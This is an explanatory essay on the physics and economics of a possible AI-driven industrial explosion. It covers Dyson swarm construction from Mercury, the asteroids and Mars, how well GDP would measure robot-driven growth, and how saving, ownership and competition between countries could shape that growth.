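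These times cover only lifting. If the original five-year lag applies and a tenth of the energy goes to lifting, machines would finish launching the one-micrometre swarm after about 24 years, and the swarm would be complete after about 29. The light swarm would take slightly less time than the original plan and would not melt the planet, although 2,000 kelvin is very hot for machinery. At 1,000 kelvin, lifting would take 16 times as long.

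The other omissions are more serious. Bare iron film only reflects or absorbs light, but a working collector also needs struts, a generator, a transmitter, a way to steer and usually a radiator. *Slysh haloes* (2026), which studies very cold swarms that aliens might build, assumes only 5 grams per square metre for film that both collects light and radiates heat. Separate collectors and radiators would double the mass. Starlink's solar arrays weigh roughly 5 kilograms per square metre, assuming they convert about a fifth of the sunlight. The original 3.92 kilograms per square metre is therefore close to what engineers can build now, while the light swarm requires them to cut the weight by a factor of several hundred.

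Iron is also a poor choice for a swarm built only from Mercury's crust. Mercury is about 70 percent metal, but most of its iron is in the core. The crust is about 35 kilometres thick and contains only about a quarter of the iron that the light swarm needs. It has far more aluminium, and a one-micrometre aluminium film weighs only 2.7 grams per square metre. Even so, the swarm would take about a fifth of all the aluminium in the crust, so the machines would have to process a layer of rock more than seven kilometres deep across the whole planet. Most of that rock could stay on Mercury, but today's smelters use about six times as much energy to make a kilogram of aluminium as it would take to launch that kilogram from Mercury.

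A swarm farther from the Sun would need more material. For the same weight per square metre, a swarm at the Earth's distance needs 6.7 times as much as one at Mercury's. *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* (2024) calculates that a shell at the Earth's distance, one millimetre thick and with the density of water, would weigh 3 × 10^23 kilograms, nearly as much as Mercury.

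### Asteroids instead of a planet

Sandberg now prefers thin foil to the heavier collectors in the preprint, and thinks the largest asteroids would supply enough material for it without taking Mercury apart. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* gives the mass of the asteroid belt as about 2.4 × 10^21 kilograms. The one-micrometre iron swarm would use about 14 percent of that, or around a third of the mass of Ceres, which supports his view. The original swarm would have needed almost 70 times the mass of the belt.

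Asteroids would also make the heat easier to handle. Small asteroids have such weak gravity that launching material from them would produce little heat, and thousands of separate bodies have far more surface for their mass than one planet does. Refining the metal would produce as much heat as on Mercury, but factories floating in space could spread out their radiators instead of sharing one planet's surface. Sandberg suggests that mining in the asteroid belt may be better for this reason.

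But sunlight in the asteroid belt is only about a fiftieth as strong as at Mercury, so early growth would be slower for the same area of panels. The finished collectors would also have to travel inwards, because a full swarm in the belt would need about 50 times the area. Thin foil collectors could make the journey as solar sails, using the pressure of sunlight, though this would lengthen the lag. One possible compromise is to grow on Mercury until heat becomes a problem and then use the industry there to start mining the asteroids. Panels on the ground could power much of that growth, since Mercury catches 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, which is 24 doublings above what the first square kilometre of panels would catch.

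### A small swarm built from Mars

Jack Smith's *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) reaches a similar number of years for a much smaller project. Smith, then an undergraduate at the University of Edinburgh, designed a swarm that would orbit Mars and supply 18.5 terawatts, the world's energy use in 2019. A journal article, *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm*, followed in 2022.

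Smith chose Mars over Mercury because Mars is cooler and much easier to reach. Robots and a few people would make 5.5 billion mirrors from Martian metals. Each mirror would be 20 metres across and weigh 290 kilograms with its electronics. Electromagnetic launchers would put the mirrors into orbit, where they would reflect sunlight to power stations on the ground. The stations would beam the power to satellites near the Earth, which would pass it on to the surface. At best, 2.8 percent of the sunlight hitting the mirrors would reach users on Earth as power.

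Smith assumes that making and launching each mirror takes 10^12 joules. With one launcher firing every five seconds, the swarm never reaches its target within 125 years, because the launcher adds only 6.3 million mirrors a year however much energy is available. Smith therefore adds one launcher a year and gets these results:

| Share of the power kept on Mars for growth | Time to reach 18.5 TW |
|---|---|
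| 90 percent | 47 years |
| 70 percent | 60 years |
| 50 percent | 83 years |

With four years at the start to set up the first factories, the total is about fifty years.

The times in the table are almost exactly inversely proportional to the share of power kept for growth. This suggests that energy, not launching, limits growth in the second version of the model. A mirror would need about two years to deliver as much energy to Mars as went into making and launching it. But 47 launchers firing every five seconds could launch only about 300 million mirrors a year, while growth at that pace would require more than 2 billion in the last year. Applying both limits raises the time from 47 years to nearly 60.

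The study also mistakenly puts Mars at 1.88 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which is actually the length of the Martian year in Earth years. The correct distance is 1.52 times the Earth's, so Mars gets about 1.5 times as much sunlight as Smith assumes. However, the calculation treats every mirror as always in sunlight, when each would spend about half of its orbit behind the planet. Correcting both errors lowers the estimate of what each mirror would deliver by about a quarter.

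The choice of orbit is a bigger problem. Smith puts the mirrors 55 kilometres above the surface to keep them clear of dust. Spacecraft at Mars use the atmosphere to slow down at around 100 kilometres, so large, light mirrors at 55 kilometres would fall almost immediately. A higher orbit would solve this but spread the reflected light more widely. At 300 kilometres, the light would cover a circle more than 12 kilometres across instead of 2.3.

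The two swarms take a similar time because the studies make such different assumptions about energy. Smith allows 3.4 gigajoules for each kilogram of satellite, nearly 40 times as much as Armstrong and Sandberg allow for each kilogram they lift, and sunlight at Mars is about 15 times weaker than at Mercury. The finished Mars swarm would supply about one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output, so all 44 doublings would still remain. Smith's estimate of fifty years mainly shows how slow growth can be when each collector takes years to collect as much energy as was used to make it.

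### Beaming the power

Both plans depend on sending power over long distances, which is hard. Smith calculated that if a transmitter one kilometre wide on Mars sent microwaves one millimetre long to a receiver 100 metres wide near the Earth, only about 0.0002 percent of the power would arrive, even when the planets were closest. Smith therefore switched to infrared light with a wavelength a hundred times shorter, and to much larger equipment.

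Mercury is an easier target because the whole planet could act as a receiver. A collector 100 million kilometres away, sending microwaves with a one-centimetre wavelength, would need a transmitter about 500 metres across to keep most of its beam on the planet. Collectors on the far side of the Sun would have to send their power through relays.

Receiving the power is harder. With the surface at 2,000 kelvin, every square metre of Mercury would take in about a megawatt, more than 100 times the sunlight there. No known electronics could convert that much power on ground that hot. If the receivers had to stay below 400 °C and could cool themselves only by radiating from the planet's surface, lifting the one-micrometre swarm would take about 110 years instead of 17 months. A practical design would probably need to keep the receivers in orbit or launch rock using equipment that stays mostly off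 the planet.

### Collisions and station-keeping

Armstrong and Sandberg note that the collectors would need careful coordination to avoid hitting or shading one another, but they do not consider this a major difficulty. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, shows how much depends on that coordination. If the collectors orbit in random directions without guidance, the average time before one of them hits another is roughly

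t ≈ orbital period / (2π × F)

where F is the share of the star's light that the swarm blocks. For a full swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, this comes to about two months. At Mercury's distance it is two weeks. Collisions would happen at tens of kilometres a second, and each would produce fragments that could destroy more collectors. Lacki estimates that such a cascade could grind a full swarm at the Earth's distance to pieces within days.

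The risk of collisions grows as the swarm does. At a thousandth of full size, the average time between collisions at Mercury's distance would be nearly 40 years, so a method that worked well early on could fail near the end of construction. Builders could arrange the orbits so that none cross, but the pull of the planets and the pressure of sunlight would slowly change them. Lacki finds that a planet or companion star can make orbits cross within some millions of years, and concludes that most swarms would not last long by astronomical standards without active upkeep. A working industry could provide that upkeep, but every collector would need a way to steer, and the industry would have to remove broken ones quickly.

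Very light collectors could hang in one place instead of orbiting, because sunlight pushes on whatever it hits. For a perfect mirror, this push balances the Sun's gravity at a weight of 1.53 grams per square metre, according to McInnes (2026), *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*. Aluminium film stays reflective at a thickness of only 15 nanometres, which weighs 0.04 grams per square metre, leaving some weight to spare for a frame. A collector that absorbs light gets only half the push, so it must weigh less than 0.77 grams per square metre. The one-micrometre iron film would have to orbit, because it is about five times too heavy to hang still even if it were a perfect mirror.

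A mirror balanced between gravity and the pressure of light could still drift, because both forces weaken with distance at the same rate and nothing would push it back. McInnes finds that a dense enough cloud of mirrors could correct this by itself. A mirror that drifted outwards would be shaded by more of the others, so it would get less light and fall back, while one that drifted inwards would get more light and move out again. This result assumes a simplified, uniform cloud, and the mirrors in its outer parts would have to be lighter still because less light reaches them. A sparse swarm under construction would benefit much less from this effect and would probably need active control.

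### How long collectors would last

Heat would also affect the collectors. A flat black panel at Mercury's average distance from the Sun, radiating from both sides, would settle at about 260 °C. *High-temperature photovoltaics for solar-electric Oberth maneuvers* (2026) assumes about 400 °C for panels at 0.3 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which is close to Mercury's nearest approach. Ordinary solar panels lose 0.3 to 0.5 percent of their output for every degree above 25 °C, according to *The Interplanetary Habitable Zone* (2026). If that rate continued up to 260 °C, they would lose at least 70 percent of their output. To deliver a third of the sunlight as power on Mercury, the swarm would need heat engines or new kinds of solar cell. Orbits farther from the Sun would keep the collectors cooler but require more of them.

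Neither the Mercury calculation nor the one-micrometre version accounts for replacing worn-out collectors. This matters most when heat limits the launch rate. If lifting a full set of collectors takes 13 years and each one lasts five years, the swarm cannot exceed about 40 percent of its full size. Recycling worn-out film in orbit would remove this limit, because the metal would not have to be launched from Mercury again.

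## Would measured economic output grow as fast as the machines?

Economists measure growth by real gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, adjusted for changes in prices. Few of them expect AI to make GDP grow at anything like the speed of Binder's robot economy, which doubles in about a year. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and colleagues surveyed economists, AI specialists, forecasters and the public. Only the AI specialists gave a typical forecast above 4 percent a year, even if AI progressed rapidly, according to Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*

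The disagreement mixes two questions. The first is whether people will remain necessary for some essential work. If they will, robot industry can't grow that fast either. The second is whether GDP would show the growth if it happened.

### Weak links

American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet growth did not speed up. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises Stanford economist Charles Jones's explanation that production has weak links. When tasks complement one another, the ones that improve slowly hold back total output, however fast the others improve.

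Similarly, if one leg of a journey takes 5 percent of the travel time, making that leg instantaneous shortens the trip by only 5 percent. Average speed rises by a factor of 1 / 0.95, or about 5 percent, and any further increase must come from the other legs.

How strongly weak links bind depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, production needs all tasks in fixed proportions. At σ = 1 or above, an unlimited supply of one task would be enough for unlimited output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out what happens when a task that accounts for a share s of all costs becomes free and unlimited. Output rises by the factor

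(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the factor is 1 / (1 − s), as in the journey. A task worth 5 percent of output then yields a one-time gain of about 5 percent. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 in their main case, which makes the gain smaller.

| Share of costs that becomes free | Output afterwards, σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (about the share of software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
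| 5 percent | 1.02 times | 1.05 times | 1.17 times |
| One third (roughly all mental work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95 percent | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The middle column is the closure formula again, with people as the missing input.

There is decent evidence that σ is below 1. Studies of how easily firms swap capital for labour mostly give values around 0.5. The share of income that goes to computers also fits the weak-links explanation. In an earlier draft, Jones and Tonetti found that this share rose to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though the amount of computing grew enormously. Farming is an older example. Harford (2025) points out in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that doubling farm productivity again would barely raise GDP, because food is now such a small part of it.

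The 19 percent gain from free mental work is probably too low, because the formula assumes that nothing else changes. In fact, half of all labour would become available for other work. If those people moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the present staff, the same model would give a gain of about 48 percent, which would still be a one-time increase.

### What past automation did

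Jones and Tonetti divide the economy into tasks that either people or machines perform, and ask how much people and machines have each improved at their tasks. Across the American industries they studied, machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did. The gap was 3.6 points for private business as a whole and 9.5 for computer manufacturing.

Firms switch a task from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself brings almost no gain. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving in a way the worker would not have. If American firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of productivity growth since then would not have happened, even if today's machines were doing the tasks already automated by 1950.

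These numbers depend on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic." They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge what share was automated in each period, which gave 33 percent for private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If automation went half as fast, the estimate of how much faster machines improved than people in private business falls from at least 3.6 points to at least 0.1. It is easy to believe that automation mattered a great deal, but the size of that gap is much less certain.

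### Two projections

Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research, which produces better machines that automate more tasks. In their first projection, machines throughout the economy keep improving as they have in private business. Growth rises slowly to 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are only 13 percent richer than if growth had stayed constant.

In the second projection, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. In the newer slides of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), it reaches 13 percent by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income becomes infinite before 2060, and by then the model no longer describes anything real. The model doesn't describe the present very well either, since it starts with growth of more than 4 percent in 2020.

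The slow start comes from the assumption that machines take over tasks gradually. In the first projection, they initially take over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. At that pace, half of those tasks would still need people after 41 years. History supports Jones on this point. Self-driving cars completed a desert race in 2005 but are only now spreading. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and there are more radiologists now than in 2016, when neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training them.

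But a robot that can learn any manual job would not take over tasks at a steady 1.7 percent a year. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, so the debate should be about how soon general-purpose robots arrive. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* similarly complains that nothing in the model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago.

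Counting tasks one by one may also mislead because tasks can depend on each other. Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford, told Epoch AI about a researcher who had to write him an email and then discuss it with him on a call. A language model could have written the email, but she would then have had to learn its wording before the call, so it was quicker to write it herself. Automation would have saved her time only if it had covered the call as well, in which case she would have had to do neither task. If much work is like this, the effects of AI will come later than task counts suggest and then more suddenly.

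Models that allow for partial automation also give widely different results. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, a result that surprised Epoch AI's researchers. Jones and Tonetti find that free, unlimited mental work would produce a one-time gain of 19 percent. It is hard to trust either number much for the years when robots can do most jobs but not all.

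### Why Moll and Imas expect 4 to 5 percent

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas say they are extremely bullish about what AI will be able to do. But in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they think growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

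They recommend thinking about how rich people will be rather than how fast their income will grow. Growth of 4.7 percent doubles income in 15 years, which already sounds like a lot. Growth of 16.6 percent multiplies it by ten in 15 years and by a hundred in 30. Working out these income levels is a good check on anyone who predicts 15 percent growth. But it shows only that the result would be strange, which doesn't rule it out, since an economy that manufactures its workforce would be strange too.

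They mainly argue that double-digit growth requires five things to be true at once. Most of the resulting objections concern the years before full automation or how people spend their money.

| What double-digit growth requires, according to Moll and Imas | Does the objection survive full automation? |
|---|---|
| Fast automation across the whole economy | No, because full automation grants it |
| Continued high spending on whatever gets automated | Yes for GDP, but less so for physical production |
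| Buyers for the output, and firms that invest to produce it | Yes |
| No cyber incidents caused by AI that destroy economic value | Yes |
| Explosive progress in technology from automated research | Mostly no, because copying existing machines doesn't need it |

The requirement about spending covers several things that affect industry differently. People may keep paying for human company and care, and this could take up most of their budgets without slowing steel mills. But scarce land and materials limit the mills too, and on Earth they would do so within several doublings.

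Moll and Imas also note that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario. According to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*, in that scenario AI does nearly all knowledge work, businesses adopt it at unprecedented speed, and growth reaches 15 percent a year. GDP in 2030 is then 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, compared with 8 percent higher in the "substantial" scenario, where AI can do half of all knowledge work. Both scenarios are about office work, so we can infer little from them about robots that build robots.

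### When no human link remains

Jones and Tonetti's model gives a very different answer if machines eventually do every task. Labour then drops out of production, and output becomes

Y = B × K

where K is the amount of capital and B is how much each unit of it produces. Doubling the capital doubles the output, which is what Shulman assumed, and if B keeps rising, growth accelerates without limit. Moll and Imas accept this as well. They say an ordinary undergraduate growth model will produce an explosion once capital can replace labour, and that nothing in standard theory keeps growth below 10 percent.

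So the two camps agree surprisingly closely about the economics of full automation. As Binder's reply to economists implied, their dispute is about technology and whether full automation will happen. Jones and Tonetti expect the last human tasks to survive for decades, and if they are right, the slow growth they predict follows.

Full automation makes fast growth possible but doesn't guarantee it. Jones and Tonetti assume that society invests 20 percent of its output, that capital is worth 2.5 years of output, and that 5 percent of capital wears out each year. If output is a constant multiple of capital (Y = B × K), these figures give growth of 0.20 / 2.5 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year. Binder's von Neumann growth rate is much higher largely because Binder assumes that all output is reinvested.

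Some jobs could also stay human without slowing the machines. The economist Pascual Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand if output is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Mining is a bottleneck for an industry that copies itself, but live theatre isn't. A sector that holds back GDP growth may therefore not limit robot production at all.

### Research that speeds up research

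Growth could also accelerate because AI improves technology, and here there is a fairly simple test. In Jones and Tonetti's model, more output pays for more research, and research raises output per person. Call the strength of this loop Φ. Growth of 1 percent in total output eventually leads to growth of Φ percent in output per person. If Φ is below 1 and the population grows at the rate n, growth settles down at

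Φn / (1 − Φ)

If Φ is above 1, each round of the loop is bigger than the one before and growth keeps accelerating.

For the computer industry's rate of progress, Φ is 2.06. For private business it is 0.95, which with population growth of 1 percent a year gives eventual growth of 19 percent a year, though the economy takes well over a century to get near that rate. This result is sensitive to small changes in Φ. At 0.90, eventual growth would be 9 percent a year, and at the threshold of 1, the growth rate would have no limit. Given how Jones and Tonetti measured automation, the data can't establish whether the economy is above or below that threshold.

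A single loop is a simplification, because better software helps chip designers, and better chips help programmers. In their May 2026 model, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek treat research as an innovation network, in which progress in one field helps research in others. Growth accelerates if the feedback through the whole network is greater than 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that a 1 percent improvement in software leads to a further 0.6 percent in software and 0.5 percent in chips, and that a 1 percent improvement in chips leads to a further 0.6 percent in chips and 0.5 percent in software. Software alone would stall, because the gains of 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 and so on total only 2.5 percent. But if both fields improve by 1 percent, each gains another 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 percent, then 1.21 percent, and the process speeds up. With many fields, growth can speed up in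 this way if the largest eigenvalue of the table of feedbacks is above 1, and in this example it is 1.1. Two fields can therefore accelerate together even if each would stall alone, and a field that nobody can automate may matter less than it seems if the feedback among the others is strong enough without it.

Models of this kind can exaggerate the speed. Trammell pointed out to Epoch AI that in the standard version, progress speeds up without limit as researchers are added. On a real assembly line, there is a limit to how much any number of engineers could improve in five minutes. He added that the models could also understate the speed, since large AI minds may divide up a problem far better than thousands of people who barely understand one another's work.

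### What real GDP measures

Suppose now that the machines do multiply. Real GDP is not a count of things, because nobody can add a tonne of steel to a haircut. Statisticians work out how fast the quantity of each good grew and take an average, in which each good counts in proportion to what people spend on it. Trammell writes this, for consumption, as

g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + …

where g₁ is the growth of the first good and σ₁ its share of spending (not the elasticity from before). A good that takes 20 percent of spending adds 0.2 percent to the total when its quantity rises by 1 percent.

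But spending shares change over time. Suppose an economy makes only factory goods and human services, such as nursing and concerts, and spends half its money on each. Robots double the output of goods every year while the quantity of services stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, goods become so cheap that they soon make up very little of total spending and add little to measured growth.

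| Year | Factory goods | Services | Share of spending on goods | Real output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50 percent | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 33 percent | 1.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 20 percent | 1.60 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 11 percent | 1.78 |
| 5 | 32 | 1 | 3 percent | 1.94 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 0.1 percent | 2.00 |

After ten years the factories make a thousand times as much as at the start, but real output has only doubled. The table's figure for real output uses continuously updated spending shares. For the same goods and services, output would have risen 512-fold if valued at year-0 prices, and by 0.1 percent if valued at year-10 prices.

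Real output can even fall. Suppose goods have fallen to 10 percent of spending and their output grows by 30 percent a year, while services, the other 90 percent, shrink by 5 percent a year because people choose to work less. Real output then grows by 0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 5, or −1.5 percent a year.

New products cause a further problem, which Trammell considers especially important. Suppose an economy produces only food, and food production grows by 10 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and people soon spend 40 percent of their money on concerts, but the number of concerts grows by only 2 percent a year. Measured growth drops from 10 percent to 6.8 percent, although people have gained something they value and lost nothing.

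GDP can also grow without making people prosperous. Trammell asked Epoch AI's listeners to imagine a Mongol economy that produces only horses. Ten horses count as twice as much output as five, so real consumption grows without limit as the herd does. Yet someone with a million horses would still live less well than a middle-class American. Trammell concludes that once general-purpose robots can copy themselves, either prosperity or GDP could explode without the other.

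This argument is strongest for consumption, but GDP also includes investment. In an industrial explosion, most new steel and robots would go into making more steel and robots, and national accounts count those machines as output when firms acquire them. As long as investment makes up a large share of spending, a yearly doubling of new machines would add tens of percentage points to measured growth. GDP is therefore more likely to fail to reflect the change if robots mostly make cheap consumer goods, or once the building boom has ended. During the boom, GDP would probably rise fast, though how fast would depend on how statisticians priced machines that had no equivalent a year earlier.

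### Better measures of physical growth

Physical quantities avoid the problem of shifting prices, but each has its own faults.

The number of robots is the easiest measure to track and perhaps the most misleading in the early years. Production of humanoid robots has grown very fast without visibly affecting the rest of industry, because it started from almost nothing. Computing power has grown enormously for fifty years, mostly because chips improved, so it is a better measure of the supply of AI than of the number of factories.

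Tonnes of steel, aluminium and copper are a closer measure of what a self-copying industry has to make, but better designs use less material. For example, switching to Binder's thin solar film could cut the tonnage while the power supply kept growing.

Energy use is the best single measure of how fast physical industry is growing. Its units don't change over time, every industry needs energy, and progress toward a Dyson swarm can be counted in doublings of energy use. It can understate growth, for example when electric motors replace less efficient engines. Electricity output avoids most of that problem, but some of its increase may only replace fuel, and that share has to be checked. If the world's electricity output began to double every two or three years, and mines and smelters grew with it, physical industry would be growing faster than ever before, even if GDP grew by only 5 percent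 a year. Growth would be happening outside physical industry, most likely in software and services, if GDP rose by 15 percent a year while electricity output hardly changed.

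## Who would reinvest the output, and what could hold growth back

A natural objection to an industrial explosion is that it would run out of customers. If car production doubled every year, for example, factories would soon make more cars than people could drive.

### Demand for goods and demand for factories

Ordinary consumer demand would be enough to drive the first few doublings of output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or more than 3.3 doublings. That doesn't count new things that cheap production would make affordable, such as custom-built mansions.

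They would not be enough for a Dyson swarm. Shared among 8 billion people, the Sun's output would give each person more than 2,000 times the power that all of humanity uses today. Dyson avoided this problem in his 1960 argument by assuming the population would grow along with industry.

However, cars for drivers would make up little of the output. The fastest-growing economy mostly produces steel, machinery and buildings, which firms buy to expand. By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour earns back its price in six weeks, so its owner has a strong reason to buy another. Production could double several times this way while consumption barely changed.

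Such a boom still needs owners with a use for what it ultimately produces. Investors usually expect to sell to consumers eventually. If consumers already had all they wanted, the owners would need another purpose, such as military strength, more computing power, or a religious or political project. Some of these wants have no obvious limit. For example, a country that wants to be stronger than its rival needs more whenever the rival expands. The objection about cars therefore fails for the first few doublings, but later growth would depend on what the machines' owners wanted.

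### How much people would save

In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how a society should divide its output between consumption and investment. In the simplest version, the best growth rate is

g = (r − d) / e

Here r is the growth rate if people reinvest everything, d is their impatience, including the risk that they never get to enjoy the proceeds, and e is the strength of their wish to even out consumption over time. If e is 1.5, each 1 percent rise in consumption makes a further unit worth about 1.5 percent less, so people who expect to be much richer next year have less reason to save for it.

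*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this rule to the growth rates that remain after accounting for construction lags and depletion. The results fit d = 0.10 and e = 1.5.

| Plant use | Growth per year, everything reinvested | Growth per year, Ramsey saving | Doubling time, Ramsey saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.45 | 0.23 | 3.0 years |
| Full production | 0.55 | 0.30 | 2.3 years |
| Emergency | 0.59 | 0.32 | 2.2 years |
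| 168 hours a week | 0.95 | 0.57 | 1.2 years |

In the last two rows, which span the range Binder considers realistic, consumption lengthens the doubling time from 9–14 months to 1.2–2.2 years.

Impatience (d) of 10 percent a year is high for ordinary times, but war or revolution could easily destroy investments in a world that changed this fast. At emergency plant use, lowering d to 0.02 would shorten the doubling time to 1.8 years, and raising it to 0.30 would lengthen it to 3.6 years. If d rose above r, people would do better not to expand at all.

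Estimates of e mostly lie between 1 and 2. In a survey of over 200 economists that Binder cites, the most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35. But these figures describe people whose incomes grow by a few percent a year. At a growth rate of 0.32, consumption rises tenfold in about seven years, and nobody has measured how much people would want still more after that. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder concedes there is no good reason to trust any particular model of saving here. An arms race would raise saving, while attractive new consumer goods would lower it.

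Saving matters less for the first doubling than for later ones. With emergency plant use and no construction lags, energy output doubles in 2.6 years if people save half of total output, 3.8 years if they save 30 percent, and just under six years if they save 20 percent. Saving more than about 70 percent shortens the doubling time by almost nothing, because the makers of machinery and metals can't expand any faster.

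In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson argued that better investment opportunities mostly raise the amount people save. He reasoned that people will supply widely varying amounts of capital at roughly the same rate of return, which depends mainly on population growth and on how strongly they evolved to discount risk and time. If he is right, the 20 percent investment rate that Jones and Tonetti assume would not last long once factories could earn 50 percent a year.

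### Who would own the machines

The average person's saving would matter less over time, because the owners who reinvest most would end up with most of the machines. For example, if full reinvestment makes capital grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, and people who reinvest everything start with 1 percent of the capital while people who reinvest half start with 99 percent, the first group will own more than the second after eleven and a half years.

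This assumes that everyone earns the same return and that no government taxes or seizes the growing fortunes. It also assumes that today's owners get a share of the new industry, which they might not. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist, gave Rob Wiblin the example of the English aristocracy, which had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Once automation is complete, though, ownership may become harder to lose. On Forethought's *ForeCast* podcast, Trammell discussed why inheritance and family dynasties would become far more important, which makes sense if nobody can earn a fortune by working.

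Governments might own or tax much of the capital. Binder points out that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this has helped keep them accountable. A state with robot factories and robot weapons would need neither, much like present rulers who live off oil revenue. Such a state could hold consumption down for years and ignore people who objected to a new mine.

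### Competition between countries

Ramsey's rule describes a single planner with no rivals. Binder thinks competition would push saving higher. In Binder's example, two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year. One saves all its output and grows at that rate, while the other saves half and grows at 0.4. After two years the first has grown fivefold and the second 2.2-fold, so the first produces a little over twice as much. After five years it produces seven times as much.

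A late start is just as damaging. If both economies double every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. This worries Binder because military power depends on industrial capacity, and an automated economy could make weapons without workers and use them with few soldiers. A small country with enough raw materials could outproduce a far more populous one.

The example exaggerates the pressure somewhat, since every country would consume some of its output. If one country saved 70 percent and the other 50 percent, the twofold gap would take more than four years to open. Higher production also doesn't by itself enable a country to conquer another, and a country with nuclear weapons could deter a much larger one. But a government that saw its rival's industry double every year would probably not want to rely on deterrence.

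### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could eventually produce over 99 percent of world output without attacking anyone. If all economies double at the same steady pace, their relative sizes never change. But if growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, the largest one pulls ahead. In Davidson's simplest model, a country that starts with output Y₀ produces after t years

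Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where k sets the pace. Suppose one bloc starts with 60 percent of world output and the other with 40 percent, and k is high enough for the larger bloc's output to become infinite after ten years. After nine years the larger bloc has grown tenfold and the smaller only 2.5-fold, which raises the larger bloc's share to 86 percent. Physical limits would end this growth before the tenth year, but by then the lead would already be large.

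A country with less than half of world output could not do this alone, because the others could trade with one another and form a larger bloc. The United States produces about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise in US output relative to the rest of the world would bring the US share to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

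Davidson thinks the best objection is that others would copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology that others had invented, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a great deal by directing, for example, German workers in German factories, but the robots they built would be in Germany. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. Members of a bloc might also hesitate to leave others behind for fear of setting a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal members left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25.

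A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that leaks would become rare once AI did the research, because no human would know the secrets. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. But if its rivals saw this coming, we should expect them to do one or the other.

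Limits on Earth would also make a lead temporary. Suppose they stop every country's growth after seven doublings. In Binder's example, the country that saves everything reaches the limit in about six years, when it is 11 times the size of its rival. The rival can catch up in another six years, unless the leader has already used up the room for waste heat. Davidson points out that the leader could make its advantage permanent by taking the solar system's resources first. It is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take 90 percent of those resources or only 60 percent.

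A single company would have a harder time. Davidson imagines one that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before rivals match its AI. To exceed the $400 trillion that everyone else owns, its capital would have to double every month. Davidson at first thought this unlikely but later found it more plausible, because AI might improve a lot before the industrial expansion began.

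If anyone won such a race, the pressure to keep growing would end. Competition can therefore explain why growth might be fast at first, but not why a winner with no rivals would build a swarm.

### Whether authoritarian states would have an advantage

In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether one could lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial race. Such a state could gain an advantage by forcing its people to consume less and by building on land whose residents object.

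The second would probably matter more at first. In Binder's model, saving everything instead of half brings the first doubling forward by only about two months. Later, when the machine industries are large, the same increase in saving would roughly double the growth rate.

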